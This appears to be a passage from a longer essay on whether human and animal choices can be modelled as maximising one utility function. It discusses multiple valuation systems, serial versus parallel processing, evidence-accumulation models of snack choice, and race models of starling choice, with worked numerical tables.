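But the planning system needs goals before it can plan, and one commenter on the essay asked where those goals come from. If a person likes food and company because of inborn reactions to them, her values may come from the reflexive system that Muehlhauser proposed to reject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose plan for AI Muehlhauser had in mind, was suspicious of the proposal because it would make the problem so much easier. He imagined someone objecting, "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!"

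Another commenter pointed out that evolution acted on the combined output of the systems, never on one of them alone. Suppose a person's attachment to her child has a total strength of 20, with 5 from the planning system and 15 from the others. There was no selection pressure to raise the planning system's share, because she looked after the child anyway. Someone who looked only at that system would conclude that she cared a quarter as much as she does. One reply was that a good planner should be able to predict what the other systems will do. But the planning system could predict her feelings for the child without valuing the child as much as those feelings do.

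Using habits can also be sensible. A shopper who buys the same rice as last time may get slightly worse rice but save half an hour of comparing packets. If a utility function for the whole person counts this effort as a downside, relying on the habitual system could maximise it, so her using that system doesn't show that it conflicts with what she wants.

There is also little reason to expect the planning system to be consistent by itself. The woman who skipped her exercise class could have been planning on both days, and Glimcher's evidence suggests that present bias like hers is in the value signal itself, so it would remain even without habits and reflexes.

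### When several values make one utility function

A person can have several internal values for the same option and still maximise one utility function. Suppose each system gives every lunch a value, and her brain multiplies these by fixed weights and adds them up:

U(x) = w₁ · planning(x) + w₂ · habit(x) + w₃ · reflex(x).

If the three values and their weights don't change, each lunch has one total. Choosing the lunch with the highest total then maximises a utility function, however much the systems' values differ.

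| | Planning | Habit | Reflex | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Sandwich | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Cake | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

With the first set of weights, she ranks salad above sandwich and sandwich above cake. No single system needs to contain this utility function. If her brain adds up the values before she chooses, the totals help cause her choice, and the mentalist reading is true of her. If the systems push her towards different lunches without producing a total, the sum may still describe her choices, but only on the as-if reading.

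Her choices are harder to model with one utility function when the weights change. Suppose she has the first set of weights when she is rested and the second when she is tired, so that she eats salad when rested and a sandwich when tired. A utility function that fits both choices needs her tiredness as an input, and it is useful only if someone can measure it before lunch. Stored habits cause a similar problem, because their values depend on what has happened to her, so the function may also need her past lunches as inputs.

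The problem is worse if the weights depend on the menu. Perhaps the sight of cake shifts her from the first set of weights to the second, so she orders salad when the café has only salad and sandwiches, but a sandwich when it also has cake. Her choices then show menu dependence, although none of the systems has changed the value it gives to any lunch.

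## Does it matter whether options are weighed one at a time or all at once?

A person evaluates options serially when she assesses them one after another, and in parallel when she assesses several at the same time. If several systems in her brain value her lunch options at once, much of the processing behind her choice happens in parallel, even though we usually describe the choice as a single process in which she considers the salad, then the sandwich, then the cake, and takes the best.

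Dmytry argued in *Neurological reality of human thought and decision making; implications for rationalism*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that the serial description is often wrong. The brain's parts are slow, working at about 100 to 200 steps per second, so it can think quickly only if many small regions work out partial answers at the same time, which it then combines. In Dmytry's view, we are aware only of a simplified model of ourselves, in which one thought follows another, and we mistake that model for how we really think.

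### Two people and one steering wheel

A commenter replied that we have to simplify any system with so many parts before we can understand it. Economists describe markets without describing every buyer, and psychologists can describe a mind without describing every neuron. Dmytry answered that some parallel systems can't be simplified into serial ones. He imagined two people in a car heading for a light pole. One pulls the steering wheel left and the other pulls it right, so the car goes straight into the pole. Both pulled so hard because they knew the middle was the worst direction, so it would be silly to explain the crash by saying that the pair compared three directions and mistook the middle one for a good compromise. Dmytry thought that a single person's decisions often go wrong like this, when parts of the brain find partial solutions that don't work together.

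Suppose the two people value the directions as follows (the numbers are invented), and we add up their values with weights w₁ and w₂.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second person | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | 2w₁ + w₂ | 0 | w₁ + 2w₂ |

If both weights are positive, the middle always comes last. With equal weights, left and right tie, but either would miss the pole.

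The people in the car combine their turns of the wheel instead of their values. If they have equal control and one turns the wheel 30 degrees left (−30) while the other turns it 30 degrees right (+30), the average is 0 and the car goes straight on. If the first person has a share w of the control, the wheel turns by −30w + 30(1 − w) = 30 − 60w degrees. Suppose the car needs a turn of at least 15 degrees to miss the pole. Then it crashes unless one of them has at least three quarters of the control.

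Dmytry is right that no ranking of the three directions describes what the car does. If a wall blocked the right, both people would pull left, because each prefers left to the pole. If a wall blocked the left, both would pull right. The car therefore takes the middle when all three directions are open, but not when the only choices are the middle and one other direction. A utility function that ranked the middle highest of the three would also rank it above each of the others in a choice between two.

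But the crash comes from averaging the turns, not from parallelism. A program that does one thing at a time could ask the first person for a turn and store −30, ask the second and store +30, then add the numbers and halve the result, and it would still hit the pole. A sequential program or a parallel machine that added up the values in the table instead would miss it. Averaging works well on a bend where one person thinks the car needs a turn of 20 degrees and the other thinks 30, because a direction between two good ones is then also good.

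The commenter also has a point, because "average the two turns" describes the car simply, without mentioning arms or muscles, but it doesn't describe anyone comparing options.

Elsewhere in the discussion, Dmytry described a tug of war in which the part of the brain with the strongest signal takes control. This is a different rule, and under it the car would miss the pole, since either person would avoid the pole if they steered alone. So to tell whether someone maximises utility, we need to know how the competition between parts of her brain is resolved, not just that they compete.

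Both kinds of process can find the best option, and both can miss it:

| | Finds the best option | Can miss the best option |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Check every option and remember the best so far | Take the first option that is good enough |
| All at once | Start a timer for each option, with shorter times for better options, and take the first to finish | Average the actions that different parts favour |

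For example, if the timer for an option worth v runs for 6/v seconds, the timers for options worth 3, 2 and 1 finish after 2, 3 and 6 seconds. The best option is chosen because its timer finishes first, even though no two values are compared.

Another commenter asked why a tug of war should matter to rational decisions. Dmytry replied that people can't decide rationally unless they keep such conflicts under control. When someone votes, for instance, group loyalty may take over even if she knows how to compare the candidates. He suggested that repeated drills might help her more than being told about her mistake.

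The commenter then suggested that careful thinking might be serial even if impulsive action isn't. This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that consciousness is like a program that does one thing at a time on a machine that does many. Dmytry disagreed. He accepted that people can deliberately compare a few solutions, but said that a parallel process they can't observe has to pick those few from a vast number of possibilities. This fits the evidence that some dinners come to mind and others don't. A person could still maximise utility over the options she thinks of by weighing them one at a time.

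Dmytry also warned that his approach could explain everything without giving any real understanding. If we can invent a new conflict between parts of the brain after each decision, the approach rules out no more behaviour than Dewey's 1-or-0 utility function does.

### Doing the work of many machines with one

A serial machine can reproduce any parallel computation, not just a simple one like averaging turns. Suppose p processors each run for t steps. The serial machine carries out the first step of each processor in turn, and stores the results separately so that no processor receives another's result too early. It then does the same for the second step, and so on. After roughly p × t steps, plus some bookkeeping, it has the same results as the p processors.

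This works for the race between timers too, because the program can track simulated time and work out which timer would finish first. A serial machine can therefore compute any function that a parallel machine can. If the brain's rule for turning menus into choices is computable, a serial program could follow it.

The simulation takes much longer, though. Suppose a billion neurons take part in a half-second decision. At 200 steps per second, each neuron takes 100 steps, for a total of 100 billion. A serial machine as slow as a neuron would need about 16 years to do them, but the driver has perhaps two seconds before she reaches the pole. A fast enough computer could make up the difference, but no part of the brain is that fast.

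A deadline can change which option a person picks. Finding the best of 1,024 options by comparing one pair at a time takes 1,023 comparisons, or about five seconds at 200 per second. Comparing 512 pairs at once, then the 256 pairs of winners, and so on, takes ten rounds, or a twentieth of a second at the same rate. If she has only one second, she can consider every option in parallel but only about 200 serially, and which 200 depends on the order of her search. Even a parallel search would hardly help the hiker if she tried every way of packing her bag.

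On the as-if reading, a model can describe a parallel brain as serial as long as it predicts choices correctly, including those made under time pressure. Someone who holds the mentalist reading also wants to know how the brain reaches those choices, and the time a person takes to choose is one of the few pieces of evidence that can be observed from outside the brain.

### Choosing as evidence builds up

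Evidence accumulation models predict both what people choose and how long they take. In these models, noisy support for each option builds up until a threshold triggers the choice. Researchers have often used them for judgements about what people see, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving. *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) adapts one of these models to choices between two snacks by including where the person is looking.

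Their model keeps a running score V, which starts at 0. The person chooses the left snack if V reaches +1 and the right snack if it reaches −1. While she looks at the left snack, the score changes every millisecond according to

V_t = V_{t−1} + d(r_left − θ · r_right) + ε_t,

and while she looks at the right snack, according to

V_t = V_{t−1} − d(r_right − θ · r_left) + ε_t.

Here r_left and r_right are her ratings of the snacks, d sets the speed, and ε_t is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the snack she isn't looking at. If θ is 1, both snacks count equally wherever she looks. If θ is 0, only the snack she is looking at counts. For values in between, she considers both snacks at once but gives more weight to the one she is looking at.

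The case where θ is 1 shows how this model relates to utility. The chance that V reaches +1 first is then very nearly

1 / (1 + e^(−2d(r_left − r_right)/σ²)).

This is the Boltzmann rule. Krajbich and colleagues' best estimates were d = 0.0002 and σ = 0.02, which make 2d/σ² equal to 1, so the utilities in the rule are the ratings themselves. The rule gives only the odds of each choice, while the accumulation model also predicts how long the choice takes.

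| Difference in ratings | Chance of choosing the better snack | Average time to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (equally good) | 2.5 seconds |
| 1 | 73% | 2.3 seconds |
| 3 | 95% | 1.5 seconds |
| 5 | 99% | 1.0 second |

We can therefore learn more about a preference from response times than from a single choice. If a customer chooses tea over coffee immediately but chooses tea over juice only after a long pause, the model implies that she values juice more than coffee, even if she never chooses between those two.

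To test whether where people look affects what they choose, Krajbich and colleagues studied 39 students who had agreed not to eat for three hours beforehand. The students rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10. They then made 100 choices between pairs of snacks they hadn't rated negatively, while a camera tracked their eyes. At the end, each student ate the snack they had picked in one randomly selected choice. The researchers fitted the model to the even-numbered choices and checked it on the odd-numbered ones.

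Students chose the snack they had rated higher only 78% of the time. They chose about a fifth of a second faster for each extra point between the ratings. The best estimate of θ for the whole group was 0.3, and the data ruled out both 0 and 1. In separate fits for each student, θ averaged 0.52 and was below 1 for 35 of the 39.

Suppose someone rates the left snack 5 and the right one 4. If θ is 0.3, the score moves on average 0.00076 per millisecond towards the left snack while she looks at it, and 0.0005 per millisecond towards the right snack while she looks at that. The score therefore drifts towards the left snack if she divides her time equally, but towards the right one if she looks at it for more than about 60% of the time. Over short periods, noise matters at least as much as this drift, since a 300-millisecond look at the left snack moves the score by 0.23 on average, while the noise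 over the same period has a standard deviation of 0.35.

The students' choices showed the biases the model predicts. For a given difference in ratings, they were more likely to choose the snack they had looked at last and the one they had looked at for longer. Students who more often looked left first also chose the left snack more often. They were no more likely to look first at the higher-rated snack than at the lower-rated one, so these biases didn't arise simply because people looked first at what they liked. However, after an adjustment for ratings, the effect of looking time differed from the model's prediction by more than chance would explain.

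People might also look longer at a snack because they are about to choose it. Krajbich and colleagues tried a simple model of this, in which looking has no effect on value. It could reproduce the link between looking time and choice, but only by predicting too many separate looks. They also cite earlier experiments in which changing how long people saw each item shifted their choices, but they say their own evidence isn't enough to prove that looking affects choice. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that looking at an option strengthened the signals of accumulated value in parts of the frontal cortex, but people viewed the options freely, so it is still unclear whether looking affects choice or the reverse.

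If looking does affect choice, a snack at eye level will sell better than its ratings suggest. We could still say that each person has a stable utility for each snack and compares them in a biased way. But an economist who fitted a utility function to sales would overestimate how much people like whatever is at eye level. The problem isn't limited to pairs. *Multialternative drift-diffusion model predicts the relationship between visual fixations and choice* (Krajbich and Rangel, 2011) extends the model to several alternatives.

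### Different processes with the same response times

Response times that rise with the number of options don't establish that people evaluate the options one at a time, for reasons Townsend (1990) explains in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*. Even if every extra drink on a café's board adds half a second to a customer's decision, she may not be going through the list one drink at a time.

Suppose she has to evaluate every drink before she orders, and each takes half a second on average with her full attention. She might evaluate them one after another. She might evaluate them all at once but share her attention between them, so that each takes longer, and whenever she finishes one, the others get its share. Or she might be able to evaluate any number of drinks at once without slowing down.

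| Drinks | One at a time | All at once, sharing attention | All at once, at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| 2 | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 0.75 s |
| 3 | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 0.92 s |
| 4 | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 1.04 s |

The first two methods give identical averages. If the time for each drink follows an exponential distribution, as the last column assumes, they also give the same spread of total times. Even the last method gets slower with more drinks, because she has to wait for the slowest evaluation and a longer list is more likely to include a slow one.

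In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg found that the time people took to search their short-term memory rose in a straight line with the number of items, and he concluded that they searched serially, one item at a time. His results ruled out parallel search at full speed, which produces a curve that flattens, but not parallel search in which the items share limited attention. More than twenty years later, Townsend complained that many psychologists still treated a straight line as proof of serial processing. He warned that if researchers agree to call a process serial for convenience, people soon take it for a fact. Similarly, a utility function that an economist introduces only to summarise choices can come to be taken for a fact about how people make them.

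Townsend also notes that two models can be mathematically equivalent without working in the same way. A serial model can produce the same response times as a parallel machine made of wires or neurons, but the machine still runs in parallel. Better experiments can often distinguish serial from parallel processing.

In one such experiment, people respond as soon as they see a target, such as a red dot, and sometimes they are shown several targets and nothing else. If they check the dots one at a time, the first dot they check is always a target, so extra targets make no difference. If they check all the dots at once, extra targets usually make them faster, because they can respond as soon as the quickest check finishes. Townsend judged that studies of this kind mostly supported parallel processing.

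Another method is to slow down the processing of two items separately, for example by dimming them. Suppose each item normally takes 300 milliseconds to process and dimming adds 100.

| | Neither dimmed | One dimmed | Both dimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other, both needed | 600 ms | 700 ms | 800 ms |
| At the same time, both needed | 300 ms | 400 ms | 400 ms |
| At the same time, either is enough | 300 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms |

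In the first row, the two delays add up. In the second, dimming both items causes no more delay than dimming one, because the delays overlap. In the last, dimming one item causes no delay because the person can respond to the other. Real processing times vary, which makes these numbers less exact, but the three patterns remain different.

Researchers can also limit the time people have. If five items appear together for 200 milliseconds, someone who processes them serially, one at a time, has only about 40 milliseconds for each, while someone who processes them in parallel has the full 200. Showing each item alone for 200 milliseconds should therefore help a serial processor a lot but leave a parallel processor doing about as well as before. Showing each item alone for 40 milliseconds instead makes no difference to a serial processor but takes away most of a parallel processor's time. Townsend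 reports that the results of both versions favoured parallel processing.

These experiments mostly asked people to recognise or find things, and choosing what one likes may work differently. Whether people process things together or one at a time also seems to depend on the task. When matching patterns in experiments, people appeared to process simple patterns in parallel but had to process complicated ones one at a time. A shopper might likewise take in the colours of five packets at once but read their lists of ingredients one by one.

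The snack model is neither strictly serial nor strictly parallel. Townsend defines serial processing as finishing one item before starting the next, but the students looked back and forth between two snacks, and the snack they weren't looking at still had some influence on their choice.

### Starlings that choose without comparing

Krajbich and colleagues assume that people compare the two snacks while they choose. Biologists who study starlings have proposed that animals can choose without comparing options. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, point out that a foraging bird usually meets one piece of food at a time and must decide whether to take it or keep searching. It learns a value for each kind of food and responds faster to better kinds. When two kinds appear together, the bird starts both responses, and the faster one wins.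 *Darwin's "tug-of-war" vs. starlings' "horse-racing"* (2010), an earlier article from the same group, presents this horse race as an alternative to a tug-of-war between the options.

The race makes an unusual prediction. If a bird had to compare two options, choosing should take longer than responding to one. In a race, choosing should take less time. Suppose a bird that meets option A alone responds after either 1 or 3 seconds, with equal chances, and responds to option B after either 2 or 4 seconds. There are four equally likely races:

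| Time for A | Time for B | Winner | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 s | A | 1 s |
| 1 s | 4 s | A | 1 s |
| 3 s | 2 s | B | 2 s |
| 3 s | 4 s | A | 3 s |

The bird picks A three times in four. Its average time for A falls from 2 seconds when A is alone to 1.67 when it picks A from the pair, and its average time for B falls from 3 seconds to 2. The times fall because slow responses tend to lose the race, so nobody observes them. The effect is larger for B because the worse option wins only when its response is unusually fast.

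Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013), in *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, tested whether a race model could predict choices. They trained starlings to peck at lit symbols for food. Every symbol brought two pellets, after a delay that depended on the symbol. In some sessions the birds saw only symbols A (5 seconds) and B (10 seconds), and in others only C (10 seconds) and D (20 seconds). During training, the symbols appeared one at a time.

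The researchers then let seven birds choose between symbols from different sessions. To predict the choices, they randomly drew one response time for each symbol from those recorded when it appeared alone, and took the symbol with the shorter time as the predicted choice.

| Choice | Predicted share for C | Observed share for C |
|---|---|---|
| B (10 seconds) or C (10 seconds) | 70.3% | 69.7% |
| A (5 seconds) or C (10 seconds) | 37.9% | 19.8% |

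The first prediction was almost exactly right, while the second got the direction of the preference right but underestimated its strength. The birds responded to both A and C in little more than half a second, which may be about as fast as they could peck, so their response times could hardly show how much they preferred A. Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that in this case the birds must have chosen in some other way.

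The preference for C over B is surprising because both gave the same food after the same delay. The birds remembered both delays correctly, since they pecked fastest at about 10 seconds for each symbol. But C had been the better option in its sessions, and B had been the worse one in its own. A utility function over amounts and delays can't explain the preference, but one that gives each symbol a learned value can. In other experiments that Kacelnik and colleagues review, starlings preferred a symbol they had met when hungry to one they had met after being fed. This preference depended on how hungry they were when they learned about the symbols, not on how hungry they were when they chose.

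Choices in the four-symbol experiment were neither clearly faster nor clearly slower than responses to single symbols. *Choosing fast and simply* (Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik, 2020) found clearer evidence with six symbols, which brought between one and four pellets after 5 to 20 seconds. The nine birds tended to prefer the symbols they responded to fastest when they saw them alone. They also responded faster on average when choosing than when they saw one symbol, especially when they chose a poor option, which was rare. For the worst symbols, the difference was about 25 seconds.

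According to Kacelnik and colleagues, four studies found that animals respond faster when choosing between options than when offered a single option, two found no difference, and none found that choosing takes longer. Kacelnik and colleagues developed the race model and ran many of these experiments themselves, but the prediction they tested could easily have failed.

A bird in such a race can look much like a utility maximiser. If we define an option's utility on each occasion as minus its response time, the fastest option always has the highest utility. A race in which each option's time is independent of the others is therefore a random utility model. If the times are exponentially distributed with an average proportional to e^−u, where u is the option's utility in the Boltzmann rule, the race gives that rule, just as the snack model does when looking makes no difference. We then couldn't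 tell from the probability of each choice whether the chooser had compared the options.

The two processes still differ in their timing. Improving the worse of two options while the better one stays the same slows an accumulating comparison, because the options are now closer in value, but speeds up an independent race, because both options now finish quickly. The students were slower when their ratings of two snacks were close, which looks more like a comparison. However, Krajbich and colleagues didn't test such a race, and the students never made a choice with only one snack on offer.

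Independent races also satisfy regularity, so a person or animal that shows a genuine attraction effect can't be choosing by such a race.

In 2022, Kacelnik and colleagues knew of no study that had directly compared how quickly people respond to a single option and to a choice between options. They expect people may choose as starlings do when they know the options from experience and act quickly. But someone buying a home from written descriptions may have to compare location and quality separately, and may take longer with each home she adds to her list.
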